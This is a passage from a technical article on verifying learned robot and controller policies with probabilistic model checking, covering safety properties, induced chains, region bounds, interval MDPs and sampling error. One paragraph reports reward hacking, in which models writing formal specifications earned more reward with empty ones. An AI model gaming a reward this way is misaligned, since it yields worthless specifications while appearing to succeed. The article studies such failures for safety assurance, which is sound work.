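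The rate of successful missions is a better measure than reward, but it can also mislead. Amir and colleagues kept 780 policies that had succeeded on at least 96% of their training missions, then used a program to search all sensor readings within given limits for one that leads to a bad action. For 752 of the policies, it found a reading at which the robot would drive into an obstacle although it could have turned away. Only two policies passed all six checks for collisions and loops. These results show that policies with similar success rates can differ greatly, but they do not give a crash rate, since a dangerous reading may be very rare.

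Reward hacking can also affect how models write formulas. *SpecRL* (2026), which trains language models to write formal specifications of programs, found that an empty specification can score higher than a meaningful one that fails verification. It therefore gives zero reward for trivial statements such as "ensures true". Engineers who use a model to draft safety properties should check that at least one bad policy violates each formula.

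### Five properties for a learned robot

Dong, Zhao and Huang (2021), in *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, made an early attempt to express requirements beyond the absence of crashes. They note that a vehicle going in circles is safe but unacceptable, and that a policy is better if it recovers quickly from danger.

A Markov chain of risk levels represents the robot's situation, based on its distance from the nearest obstacle. The risk is negligible beyond 3 metres. Three levels of "benign failure" cover shorter distances, with 2 to 3 metres as the mildest, and the last state is a crash. Each moment in recorded runs of the trained policy was assigned to a level, and the transition probabilities are the observed frequencies of moves between levels. A second, two-state chain ends the mission at each step with probability 1/*l*, where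 *l* is the average mission length.

In their definitions, "complete" means the mission has ended without a crash, "critical" means the robot is at the worst risk level short of a crash, and "negligible" means it has returned to negligible risk. Both "critical" and "negligible" also require the mission to be still in progress. The example values come from 100 invented missions. Forty become critical, after 20 steps on average, and ten of those crash. The 90 missions that do not crash last 100 steps on average.

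| Property | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | P=? [ F complete ] | 0.90 |
| Robustness | P=? [ F (critical ∧ F complete) ] / P=? [ F critical ] | 30/40 = 0.75 |
| Resilience | 1 − (expected total deviation until complete) / (largest deviation × expected steps until complete) | 1 − 60/(3 × 100) = 0.80 |
| Detection | 1 − (expected steps until critical) / (expected steps until complete) | 1 − 20/100 = 0.80 |
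| Recovery | expected steps until the robot has been critical and then negligible, minus expected steps until critical | 35 − 20 = 15 steps |

"Deviation" adds up a penalty for each step spent away from negligible risk. The example uses penalties of 1, 2 and 3 for the three levels and a total of 60 per completed mission.

The definitions also have problems. The paper describes resilience as applying only to successful missions, but its formula as written gives infinity whenever a crash is possible, because the paper adopts the standard convention of infinite reward for runs that never reach the target. The definition of detection is odder, because a robot scores higher the sooner it gets into a critical situation. The definition of "complete" does not require the robot to reach its goal.

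The researchers trained a policy for a Turtlebot3, a small wheeled robot with a laser scanner, in a simulated maze. They also set up a laboratory with fixed and moving objects. They tried up to 500 recorded runs per chain and settled on 300 because the results barely changed beyond that. They did not calculate confidence intervals.

They then tracked the properties over the first 300 training episodes. At first the policy avoided crashes but did not reach its goal, so safety was high and mission success was low. This is a milder form of the problem of the robot that never moves, because a training episode also ended, and counted as complete, when the robot had been stuck for more than 1,000 steps. Once the robot had found the goal, training improved its success rate. Resilience and detection stabilized but did not improve, which the researchers attribute to a training objective that did not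 include them. They conclude that standard training cannot improve such properties. Testing one algorithm on one robot is weak evidence for such a general claim, but the explanation is plausible.

In their last experiment, Dong and colleagues raised the sensor noise for a well-trained policy from 0.1 to 2.0, measured as the spread of a half-Gaussian distribution. Safety and robustness fell, while detection and resilience rose. The researchers see a conflict between these properties that may require trade-offs in training. Much of the conflict seems to come from how the properties are defined. Noise brings the robot into critical situations sooner, which automatically raises the detection score. The researchers suggest that resilience may rise because the worst missions now end in crashes and are excluded from the calculation. The higher resilience score would be misleading as evidence of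 safety, because the robot has become more dangerous.

They left recovery out of the experiments because PRISM and Storm could not calculate expected rewards for nested formulas of this kind.

Later work by members of the same group moved away from the five properties. In *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*, Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2022) estimated the probability that an underwater vehicle crashes while docking, again averaging over starting states, with each starting region weighted by how often it occurs. The vehicle's reliability was low, which they attributed to training that rewarded fast docking and left out safety.

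He and colleagues did change the training objective, by adding their limit on the worst tenth of missions. In simulation, their policy collided on 1.7% of missions, against 4.0% for the policy with the lowest average cost, although both figures varied widely between training runs. They also calculated a "safety rate", the share of visited states in which the robot would avoid a collision during the next control step despite small sensor errors. When they moved the policy to a physical robot, collisions rose to 8.0%, but the safety rate stayed at about 99%. The researchers take the steady rate as a sign that the policy keeps its safety margins in the real world. But because the rate hardly changed while collisions increased almost fivefold, an assurance case cannot use it as a substitute for measuring the collision hazard.

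### Hazards that nobody thought of

All of this work starts from a list of hazards, and a hazard missing from the list will have no formula. The checker can then return excellent results for every property even though the robot does something harmful that none of them covers. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (2021) describes policies for robotic surgery that had no violations of the properties considered in their training but significantly higher violation rates on others. Improving the first set may have pushed the robot into configurations that were unsafe in other ways.

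Defenders of formal properties can reply that a written formula at least lets reviewers find omissions. A reviewer can check whether each hazard has a formula, and can also read the model's list of variables. If no variable records whether a fire exit is clear, no formula can cover a blocked exit. Reviewers can also inspect a reward function if developers publish it, but it merges every concern into one number. Of the ten papers Knox and colleagues studied most closely, only one fully described its reward function and the related training settings.

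The reply works well for hazards that somebody recorded but never expressed as a formula, and for those that a reviewer with different experience would think of. It does little for a hazard that nobody involved can imagine, because the reviewer will not notice that its formula is missing. Even in the surgical example, the researchers found the extra violations only because they had already written the extra properties. Developers can miss fewer hazards by having a separate team repeat the hazard analysis and by adding a formula after each incident or near miss. They cannot calculate how many hazards they have still missed, so the assurance case should list "the hazard analysis is incomplete" as a defeater and justify accepting the remaining doubt.

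## Checking a neural network policy inside a known environment model

The third premise is that the model contains the policy that will control the real system. Otherwise, even a well-written formula is of little use. To examine this premise alone, we assume for now that the environment model is accurate. A model checker needs a list of states and transitions, but a trained policy is a file of weights. If the system has finitely many states, engineers can run the network in each reachable state. If it has infinitely many, they can calculate what the network might do across whole regions of states.

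### Running the network in every reachable state

For the four-state robot, the program starts from the state "clear" and adds the two possible next states, "near obstacle" and "goal". It then feeds "near obstacle" to the network and gets an action, say "turn". It looks up "turn" in the MDP, adds the transitions to "clear", "crash" and "goal", and ignores "drive on". When it finds no new states, the induced chain is complete, and the checker returns 0.84%.

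*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool of the same name that follows this procedure and passes the chain to Storm. The tool needs only the network's outputs, so it works for networks with any number of layers.

The chain can be much smaller than the full MDP because it omits the actions the policy never takes and the states that only those actions could reach. Suppose the robot in the 20 by 20 room keeps to a route of 40 cells. With four headings and ten battery levels, it can reach at most 1,600 of the 16,000 states.

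The published savings vary widely. In the table below, the taxi and grid results come from Gross and colleagues, the bridge results from a 2026 maintenance study, and the blood bank results from Gross (2026). Both 2026 papers are titled *COOL-MC*, after the tool.

| Task | States in the full MDP | States in the induced chain |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi with limited fuel | 8,576 | 252 |
| Maintenance of three bridges | 156,579 | 27,856 |
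| Blood bank ordering platelets | 1,684,220 | 5,209 |
| Avoiding two obstacles on a 10 by 10 grid | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 |

On the grid, the agent and the two obstacles can each be in any of 100 cells, which gives 1,000,000 combinations of positions. The policy seems to rule out none of them, but the chain still has fewer transitions than the full MDP, 29 million instead of 119 million, because it keeps only one action per state. Storm ran out of memory on the full MDP but could analyse the chain, which took 52 minutes to build and less than 4 to check. On a 12 by 12 grid, the check failed even on the chain.

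The blood bank study shows what the method can contribute to a safety argument. Platelets keep for about five days, so ordering too many wastes them and ordering too few endangers patients. Gross trained a network to choose each weekday's order, from 0 to 30 units, based on the day and the age of the stock. The model draws each day's demand at random, at rates taken from a Dutch regional blood bank. The property checked, P=? [ F≤200 empty ], is the probability that the stock runs out within 200 steps, or 100 days, since each day has one step for the order and one for the demand. The result is 2.9%. If the risk stayed constant, the bank would have about a 10% chance of running out within a year.

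Storm could also solve the full MDP in this case. The best possible policy runs out with a probability of about 3 in 10 billion, so the trained policy is much riskier than it needs to be. Gross notes that a more detailed model would soon be too large to solve in full, while the induced chain would remain manageable for longer. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) likewise combines bounds over all policies with an analysis of the trained one.

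The 2.9% figure also depends on the second premise, that the property expresses the hazard. In the model as Gross describes it, patients use stock and the day's order arrives in the same step, and "empty" means that no units remain after the delivery. A day when the bank could not meet demand but then received a delivery would not count as empty, so the figure probably understates the chance of a shortage.

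### Policies that choose at random

Many training algorithms produce a policy that chooses actions at random, for example turning with probability 0.9 and driving on with probability 0.1. The 2022 version of COOL-MC always took the most probable action. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) instead weights each action's transitions by that action's probability. Near an obstacle, the robot's chance of crashing on the next step is then 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.028, and its crash probability from clear floor is 1.17%. This violates a 1% limit, but checking only the most probable action would give 0.84%, and the robot would pass.

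The difference can be much larger. For a policy that plays a climbing game, Gross and Spieker calculated a collision probability of 0 when the policy always took its most probable action and 1 when it chose actions according to its actual probabilities. The property had no time limit, so even a tiny chance of collision at each step could add up to certainty. In their two other games, both methods gave the same rounded results.

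This method loses much of the memory saving because the usual output layer for neural network policies gives every action a positive probability, so the chain includes every state that any policy could reach. In all four tests, the chain had the same number of states as the full MDP.

### Where the method stops

Building the chain requires a finite set of states, but a robot's distance from a wall can take any value. Engineers can round distances to the nearest centimetre, but they then have to show that the rounding does not hide a crash.

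The policy's action must also depend only on the current state. Some policies use a recurrent network, which summarises past inputs in a list of numbers. Each state of the chain would have to include this summary, and almost every history would produce a different one. Grouping similar summaries makes the model finite, but the groups may contain summaries that no real history produces, and these can cause false alarms. Marzari and colleagues count recurrent policies among the main open problems.

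Large inputs make checking difficult because the environment model has to supply everything the network takes in. This is easy for a battery level and very hard for a camera image, so modellers often replace the camera with an estimated error rate.

### Bounding the network over a region

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) introduces MOSAIC, a method for continuous states. MOSAIC groups states into boxes, such as all states with a distance from 1 to 2 metres and a speed from 0 to 1 metre per second.

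A simplified example uses only a robot's distance from a wall. The robot starts between 1.0 and 2.0 metres away, and coming closer than 0.6 metres counts as a failure. At each step, it moves 0.4 metres towards the wall or away. One command in five sticks, and the robot then makes the move twice. The network sends the robot forward if it is more than 1.3 metres away and back otherwise, but the program has to find this rule.

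1. The program calculates upper and lower bounds on the network's outputs over the whole box. If they do not show that the network takes the same action everywhere, it halves the box and tries again. It ends up with a "back" piece from 1.0 to 1.3 metres and a "forward" piece from 1.3 to 2.0.
2. It works out where each piece can go. The forward piece moves to between 0.9 and 1.6 metres with probability 0.8, and to between 0.5 and 1.2 metres with probability 0.2.
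3. It counts any box that touches the failure zone as a failure. The box from 0.5 to 1.2 metres does, because it includes distances below 0.6.
4. It repeats these steps up to the chosen horizon, and the boxes become the states of an MDP. The choices in this MDP are between pieces of a box, because the model does not record where in the box the robot is. PRISM calculates the maximum failure probability over these choices, which is 0.2 for one step.

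Apart from numerical error, this bound can be too high but never too low. The real robot's position always lies in some piece of the model's current box, and the maximum accounts for every possible choice of piece. Each outcome of the command takes the robot to a position inside the matching next box, with the same probability as in the model. If the robot is in the failure zone, its box touches the zone, so the box counts as a failure. Every real path to failure therefore has a counterpart in the model, and the maximum is at least as high as the true probability of failure.

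In the example, the robot can fail on its first step only if it starts between 1.3 and 1.4 metres from the wall. MOSAIC narrows down such areas by halving the starting boxes whose bounds are too high and repeating the calculation. The first split shows that starting between 1.5 and 2.0 metres is safe for one step, and the second shows the same for 1.0 to 1.25 metres, so two rounds clear three quarters of the starting range. Developers could then allow the robot to start only from the cleared areas.

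Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on networks that balance a pendulum or a pole on a moving cart, with commands that stick one time in five. They reached a horizon of seven steps on both, which is 0.14 seconds in the standard version of the cart benchmark. The pendulum model grew from about 160,000 states to 225,000 after 50 rounds of refinement, and the analysis took roughly 50 minutes.

### Ranges of probabilities

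If a policy chooses at random, its probabilities can change gradually across a region, so the program may never find pieces in which they are constant. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) therefore attaches a range of probabilities to each transition. If the network brakes with probability 0.6 in one corner of a region and 0.8 in another, the range must include both values. The paper finds the ranges by solving optimisation problems for the network's largest and smallest outputs, and splits regions until no range is wider than a chosen limit.

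The result is an interval MDP, and the checker uses both the worst piece and the worst probabilities within the ranges. The soundness argument still applies because the network's true probabilities are among those the checker covers. The published proof instead uses the upper bound of every range at once, and these bounds can add up to more than 1. Replacing them with the true probabilities fixes the proof.

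The next table gives the lowest and highest upper bounds on the failure probability obtained with different settings, such as the shape of the regions and the maximum width of the ranges.

| Benchmark | Steps | Lowest bound | Highest bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, narrow range of starts | 20 | 0 (1 minute) | 0 (2 minutes) |
| Bouncing ball, wide range of starts | 20 | 0 (33 minutes) | 0.63 (30 minutes) |
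| Cruise control | 7 | 0.031 (152 minutes) | 0.62 (29 minutes) |
| Pendulum | 6 | 0.057 (69 minutes) | 0.057 (71 minutes) |

The settings alone change the bounds for cruise control by a factor of 20, so a high bound is not evidence that a policy is dangerous. The horizons are typically the longest the program could complete within three hours.

### Why the bounds loosen with the horizon

The method overestimates slightly at every step, and the errors build up. A box of positions and speeds usually turns into a slanted shape after one step, and the smallest box around that shape contains states the system cannot reach. The next step starts from this larger box. If the boxes grew 10% wider at each step, they would be about twice as wide after 7 steps and 117 times as wide after 50. The checker also picks the worst piece of the box anew at each step, as though the robot could move freely within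 its box between steps. Eventually, most boxes touch a failure state. Octagons, which can have slanted sides, gave smaller bounds than rectangles in all the cruise control comparisons, but they only slow the build-up of errors.

Chaining short bounds together does not solve the problem. If the bound of 0.031 for seven steps of cruise control applied afresh every seven steps, the combined bound over 140 steps would be 0.47.

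An assurance case has to justify the horizon as well as the bound, because a short horizon can also miss a crash that is certain to happen. In the cruise control benchmark, the car may start 3 metres behind another vehicle and travel at 32 metres per second while the vehicle ahead travels at 28. It can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, so it would need a gap of at least 8 metres to slow to the other vehicle's speed without crashing. Under any policy, it crashes after about 0.84 seconds. The bound of 0.031 can be correct only if the seven steps end before then.

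### Checking one decision at a time

Step-wise verification checks single decisions and leaves out the environment, which avoids the problem of long horizons. For the car, an engineer might require that the network never accelerates when the gap is less than 10 metres. A network that always brakes passes this check for every input, but the car still crashes from the start described above.

*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) gives an example in which a neural network policy chose optimal actions in more states but stopped meeting its requirement. A simulated taxi had to complete two jobs and never carry a passenger when it had less than 4 units of fuel. A language model wrote the network's weights and then edited them. In one run, the edits raised the share of states in which the network chose an optimal action from 37.9% to 98.4%,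 but the probability of meeting the requirement fell from 1 to 0. This can happen because the share gives equal weight to states the taxi never reaches, while one wrong decision on its route can be enough to violate the requirement.

A policy could score 100% and still fail. Gross counts an action as optimal if the best possible result can still be achieved after it. Suppose a robot can reach its goal from either of two neighbouring cells. Moving between them is optimal in both directions, because the robot can still reach the goal afterwards. A policy that always makes these moves would go back and forth forever without reaching the goal.

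Induced chains and region-based models are both multi-step methods in the classification that Marzari and colleagues proposed in their July 2026 survey. Only three entries in their tool comparison are multi-step, and they found no standard benchmarks for such methods. They identify scalability as the main bottleneck. Rare events over long horizons are especially hard, because worst-case methods either miss them or greatly overestimate them.

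Step-wise tools are faster and can help developers find faults. On one aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark in the survey, an exact tool took 6,352 seconds to map all the unsafe inputs, while three approximate tools covered about 90% of them in 13 seconds or less. Developers can use such a map to decide where a policy needs more training.

### Is the checked policy the deployed one?

The robot may follow a different policy from the one in the model even if the weights are identical. During training, an agent takes some random actions to discover better ones, and developers may forget to switch this off. If the four-state robot still drives on at one obstacle in ten, its crash probability is the 1.17% calculated earlier instead of 0.84%. The developers can show from the deployed configuration that random actions are switched off, or include them when checking the policy.

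The deployed software also needs a rule for actions that are impossible in the current state. If the bridge policy in *COOL-MC* chooses repairs that cost more than the remaining budget, the tool substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order, which is to do nothing to any bridge. If the deployed software instead left the decision to an engineer, the calculated probability would be for a different policy from the one deployed.

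The bridge policy takes the year as an input, and the model ends after 20 years. The probability that a bridge fails in that time is 3.55%. When the researchers made the policy treat every year as one of the last four, the probability rose to 7.5%. The policy seems to have learned to neglect maintenance whose benefits come after year 20. If an operator kept using the policy beyond then, with the year input still set to one of the last four years, the bridges would probably get this poorer maintenance.

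Rounding can change an action too. Suppose the network's outputs near an obstacle are 2.0001 for turning and 2.0000 for driving on. On a small computer that uses 16-bit numbers, both become 2, and the software may break the tie by taking the first action on its list. If that action is driving on, the crash probability is 3.9% instead of 0.84%. A new version of a numerical library can also change the action if it adds numbers in a different order.

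If the policy is deterministic, engineers can test for all these differences directly by running the deployed software on the deployed hardware in every state of the induced chain and comparing its actions with the recorded ones. The blood bank example would need 5,209 comparisons. The test should start from raw inputs, so that it detects errors such as sending centimetres to a network trained on metres. Gross and colleagues state that their tool assumes no formal relation between the training environment and the checked model, so the developers have to show that the inputs match.

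With continuous states, a complete comparison is impossible. Engineers can instead calculate the largest possible rounding error in the network's outputs and find every action that this error could cause to rank highest. The checker then assumes the policy takes the worst of these actions. COOL-MC offers a similar analysis for imprecise sensors. If a fuel gauge cannot distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10, the tool allows every action the policy would take at any of those levels and calculates the best and worst cases.

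Engineers have to repeat the whole check after retraining, because an apparent improvement can destroy a safety property, as the taxi example shows. For the bridge policy, building and checking the chain took 51 seconds. Reviewers also need to know whether the weights have changed since the check. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. If the assurance case includes the hash of the checked weights, a reviewer can compare it with the hash of the file on the robot. The case should also specify the software versions, the number format, the input encoding and the rules for choosing and replacing actions.

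A matching hash does not justify using the policy for a new task. Gross took six taxi networks that completed two jobs with probability 1 and checked them, unchanged, on three jobs. Four completed the third job with probability 1, and the other two completed it with probability 0.

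## When the model's probabilities are estimated from data

The checks on neural network policies assumed that the environment model was accurate. The probabilities in that model usually come from counting events in tests. The fourth premise is that these probabilities match the real environment. It can fail if the counts are too small, but larger counts do not help if the model's states omit something important or the data came from an unrealistic simulator.

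### How sampling error reaches the result

Suppose the developers of the four-state robot recorded 500 complete missions under the policy that always drives on. The robot came near an obstacle 200 times. From there, it returned to clear floor 160 times, crashed 20 times and reached the goal 20 times. The model's crash probability of 0.1 is therefore an estimate, 20/200.

The usual 95% interval around an observed proportion *p* extends 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) on either side. For 20 crashes in 200 visits this is 0.042, so the interval runs from about 0.058 to 0.142. If *c* is the crash probability near an obstacle and the chances of meeting an obstacle (0.3) and of returning to clear floor (0.8) stay fixed, the robot's equations give an overall crash probability of 0.3*c*/0.76. This is 3.9% at the point estimate and ranges from 2.3% to 5.6% over the interval, so the data don't rule out a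 crash probability above the claimed limit of "at most 5%". A one-sided 95% bound, which is reasonable because only the upper end matters for safety, is still above the limit at 5.3%.

The same formula shows how much more data they need. The 5% limit requires *c* to be at most 0.127. If the observed crash rate stayed at 10%, the upper end of the two-sided interval would fall below 0.127 after about 490 visits, or roughly 1,200 missions.

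Parker distinguishes randomness in the environment from lack of knowledge about it. More data reduces only the lack of knowledge. After a million visits, the developers would know the crash probability very precisely, but the robot would crash as often as before.

### Interval and robust MDPs

A realistic model can have thousands of uncertain probabilities, and an interval MDP lets engineers pass all their intervals to the checker at once. Bacci and Parker used interval MDPs to bound a network's action probabilities over a region, but here the intervals come from limited data. The checker considers every choice of probabilities that stays within the intervals and adds up to 1 in each state. A robust MDP, also called an uncertain MDP, generalizes this to sets of probabilities of any shape.

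For a fixed policy, the highest possible crash probability satisfies

*x*(*s*) = max over allowed distributions *p* of Σ *p*(*s′*) *x*(*s′*)

With intervals, the maximum crash probability is easy to find. The checker assigns each next state its lower bound, then adds the remaining probability to the most dangerous state up to its upper bound, then to the next most dangerous, until none is left. Near an obstacle, the robot's lower bounds are 0.058 for a crash, 0.745 for clear floor and 0.058 for the goal, which leaves 0.139. Adding 0.084 to the crash state brings it to its upper bound of 0.142, and the other 0.055 brings clear floor to 0.8. The overall crash probability is again 5.6%.

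This calculation still treats the 0.3 chance of meeting an obstacle as known. If the developers estimate it from the same missions, four intervals must all contain their true values. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes the standard solution, which is to divide the permitted error among the transitions. For 95% confidence overall, each interval needs 98.75% confidence. The wider intervals give an overall crash probability between 1.5% and 7.4%.

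Counting whole missions gives a tighter interval from the same data. Twenty crashes in 500 missions is 4%, with a 95% interval from 2.3% to 5.7%. The interval model's bounds are looser because they are calculated as if every estimate were wrong in the dangerous direction at once. But the model can combine data from different tests. If engineers have measured what happens when the robot turns near an obstacle, they can bound the risk of a retrained policy that turns there, even if that policy has never completed a mission.

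Engineers can reduce the loss of precision if they know that several transitions share a cause. Schnitzer and colleagues describe a Mars rover that receives commands through two unreliable satellite channels. The chance of successful communication varies by location but depends everywhere on the same two unknown reliabilities, so observations in one place also provide information about the others. Using separate intervals for each transition in the smallest rover model, with 100,000 recorded runs and 99.9% confidence, the researchers could only place a good policy's probability of success between 0 and 0.797. Using the shared structure narrowed the range to between 0.488 and 0.515 and increased the calculation time from 92 to 115 seconds.

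The shared structure is an assumption that data can contradict. Suppose a model uses one wheel-slip probability for the whole building, and the measured interval is 1% to 2% on carpet and 4% to 6% on tiles. No single value fits both, but a model with separate intervals for carpet and tiles would not reveal this conflict. Schnitzer and colleagues show that if the assumed structure is right, such a contradiction occurs with probability no greater than the permitted error, so finding one is evidence against the model.

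### Sampling guarantees and when to stop

Many learning methods offer a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, which means that the reported probability is within a chosen distance of the true one, at a chosen confidence. A common way to obtain it is Hoeffding's inequality, which gives an interval of ±√(ln(2/γ)/(2*N*)) after *N* observations, where γ is the permitted probability of error. For 200 visits and γ = 0.05 this is ±0.096, more than twice the width used above. Because the inequality holds for every sample size and every true probability, its intervals are wide when the event is rare. The Clopper–Pearson interval also guarantees its confidence level, but it is much narrower here, from 0.062 to 0.150.

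A more serious error, easy to make with any of these intervals, is to calculate an interval, find it too wide, and keep collecting data until the result looks good. A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value at one sample size chosen in advance. If the developers calculate it at five equally spaced sample sizes, the chance that at least one interval misses is about 14%, and it keeps rising with further calculations.

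*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) reports this flaw in six of seven earlier methods for learning interval MDPs. The flaw invalidates those six methods' proofs of correctness. The seventh avoided it by splitting the permitted error across all the rounds, which is sound but wasteful. Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, which are series of intervals with one guarantee for the whole series, so developers may stop sampling whenever they like. Their tool needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best method.

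An assurance case should include the rule for stopping data collection as well as the counts. A reviewer who sees only "20 crashes in 200 visits" cannot tell whether the developers planned 200 visits or stopped there because the estimated crash rate had just fallen.

### Why rare transitions need so much data

A small error in a transition probability can cause a large error in the result. The patrolling robot for which value iteration gave a wrong answer has a 1 in 10 million chance of crashing at each step and the same chance of finishing. If these chances are estimated as 0.5 in 10 million for crashing and 1.5 in 10 million for finishing, the fitted model gives the robot a one-quarter probability of eventually crashing, instead of one half.

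*Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains* (Bazille et al., 2020) proves a limit on this magnification. If the model includes every possible transition, and the errors in the probabilities leaving any one state add up to at most η, then the error in the probability of reaching a failure is less than *ℓ*η/*C*. *C* is the smallest probability, across all states where the outcome is still open, that the outcome is settled within *ℓ* steps. For the patrolling robot, *ℓ* is 1, *C* is 2 in 10 million and η is 1 in 10 million, so the limit is 0.5, while the true error is 0.25. When *C* is small, a useful limit requires a very small η, and therefore very many observations.

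The sample size also depends on which properties engineers want to check. Bazille and colleagues tested a 64-state model of nine components that fail and are repaired, allowing an error of 0.1 at 95% confidence. Estimating the chance that all nine components fail before the system returns to its starting state took 1,386 observed transitions on average. A model accurate for every formula in computation tree logic, a relative of PCTL without probability thresholds, took 1,872,863. Some of these formulas concern what happens after all nine components have failed, so the method must observe that very rare state many times. A 200-state model with 40,000 transitions but no rare states took only 79,823 observed transitions.

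Transitions that never appear in the data cause a different problem. Suppose a robot waits at a door that was shut at all of 1,000 checks. The robot will eventually get through with probability 1 if the door has a one in a million chance of opening at each check, but with probability 0 if the door is locked. No finite number of checks can distinguish the two cases. Kueffner and colleagues note that guarantees without a time limit therefore need outside knowledge about which transitions are possible or how small the probability of a possible transition can be.

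Engineers can often supply the first kind of knowledge from the design. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that if each transition is either known to be impossible or has a lower bound above zero, methods for ordinary MDPs also work for interval MDPs, even for complicated properties over unlimited time. For simple questions about reaching a crash, the checker can also handle intervals that include zero.

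### Bayesian estimates

A Bayesian analysis starts with a distribution over possible values of an unknown probability and updates it with the data. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (Belzner and Wirsing, 2021) applies this to complete runs of a policy. It starts with a uniform distribution, which treats all success rates as equally plausible. After *s* safe runs and *v* violations, the updated distribution is Beta(*s* + 1, *v* + 1). The confidence that the policy meets its requirement is the share of this distribution above the required success rate. The developers specify the required rate and the required confidence separately.

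The robot's record of 480 safe missions and 20 crashes gives 82% confidence that its crash rate is at most 5%. If the assurance case requires 95% confidence, the developers need more data or a better policy.

The same method works for single transitions. A program can draw a value for each uncertain probability from its updated distribution, solve the chain, and repeat this thousands of times. The share of results below 5% is the confidence in the claim. Unlike the interval model, this method does not assume that all the estimates err in the dangerous direction at once.

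The weakness of Bayesian estimation is its dependence on the starting distribution, which matters most where data is scarce. If the robot has visited a state ten times without crashing, a uniform starting distribution gives an expected crash probability of 1 in 12. A model with many such states may reflect the starting distribution more than the tests. The starting distribution also matters when developers stop testing as soon as the confidence is high enough, as Belzner and Wirsing do. Bayesian confidence remains valid under this stopping rule, but only on average over the starting distribution, whereas a confidence sequence limits the error for each possible crash rate.

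### A failure rate counted twice

Suppose the developers now fit the whole chain to their 500 missions by counting. The robot left clear floor 660 times, 500 at the start of a mission and 160 after returning from an obstacle. It came near an obstacle on 200 of these occasions, so the estimated probability is 200/660, or 0.303. Solving the equations with this value gives a crash probability of exactly 4%, the same as the rate the developers had already observed, 20 crashes in 500 missions.

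The two numbers always agree. Let *N* be the number of missions, *n*(*s*) the number of times the robot left state *s*, and *n*(*s*, *t*) the number of moves from *s* to *t*. Every mission ran to its end, so the robot left each state as often as it started there or arrived there:

*n*(*s*) = starts in *s* + Σ *n*(*r*, *s*), summed over all states *r*

The fitted probability of moving from *r* to *s* is *n*(*r*, *s*)/*n*(*r*). Substituting this and dividing by *N* gives

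*n*(*s*)/*N* = share of missions starting in *s* + Σ (*n*(*r*)/*N*) × *p*(*s* | *r*)

The expected numbers of visits in the fitted chain satisfy the same equations. These have only one solution, because every recorded state leads to the end of some mission, so *n*(*s*)/*N* is the expected number of visits to *s*. To get the failure probability, multiply each expected number of visits by the fitted chance of failing on the next step, and add up:

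Σ (*n*(*s*)/*N*) × (*n*(*s*, fail)/*n*(*s*)) = Σ *n*(*s*, fail)/*N* = observed failures / *N*

An assurance case that lists "4% in testing" and "4% by model checking" as separate evidence counts the same 20 crashes twice. The agreement also doesn't validate the model, because the proof doesn't use the Markov assumption and the numbers would match even if the states were badly chosen. Bazille and colleagues prove an equivalent result for failures between two visits to a starting state. They conclude that learning a chain for this purpose takes as many samples as estimating the failure rate directly.

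The equality holds only when the runs are complete and the probabilities come from plain counts. It can fail if the developers cut missions short, add small probabilities for unseen transitions, or take some numbers from other tests. It applies to any system modeled this way, including the language-model agents whose recorded traces ProbGuard counts.

A fitted chain is still useful for other questions. It can give the crash probability from a different starting point, such as 13.2% for a robot that is already near an obstacle. It can also predict the effect of a change. If a new floor plan halved the chance of meeting an obstacle, the crash probability would fall to about 1.7%. Both answers depend on the Markov assumption that the model's states capture everything relevant about the past. The second also assumes that the remaining obstacles are as dangerous as those removed.

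### States that are too coarse

An abstraction is a smaller model in which each state stands for many states of the real system. Suppose the robot arrived near an obstacle 200 times, and crashed on 16 of the 40 fast arrivals (40%) and 4 of the 160 slow ones (2.5%). The model combines both kinds of arrival into a single state with a crash rate of 10%. The model's overall figure of 4% is still right for the missions in the data. But if the operators raise the speed limit and the robot always arrives fast, the crash rate at each obstacle will quadruple, while the model's prediction will stay the same.

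Coarse states can also distort a model's time estimates. For example, a robot might patrol back and forth along a corridor, taking ten steps to cross it. If the model's states record the robot's position but not its heading, the estimated probabilities of moving left and right will each be one half in every cell between the ends. The fitted chain is then a random walk, which takes 100 steps on average to cross the corridor. Model checking would give this incorrect crossing time even if it analysed the chain without error.

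Developers can look for such problems by comparing what happens after different histories, provided they logged the variable that distinguishes those histories. The difference between a 40% crash rate after fast arrivals and a 2.5% rate after slow ones is far too large to be chance, so the model needs speed as a variable. But splitting the state by speed leaves fewer observations for each part. With only 40 fast arrivals, the 95% interval for their crash rate runs from about 25% to 55%. The split removes an error in the model but increases the sampling error, which developers can at least calculate.

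### Learned perception as a table of error rates

No model checker can list every image a camera might produce. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing the camera and the neural network that processes its images with a table of error rates. They build on DeepDECS, a method by Calinescu and colleagues. According to *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025), DeepDECS uses probabilistic model checking to synthesise controllers for systems that perceive their surroundings through neural networks.

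The case study is an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's position and heading from each image, and a controller steers accordingly. The researchers divided positions into five classes and headings into three, then ran the network on 11,108 images with known answers. These are the results for heading:

| True heading | Images | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
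|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
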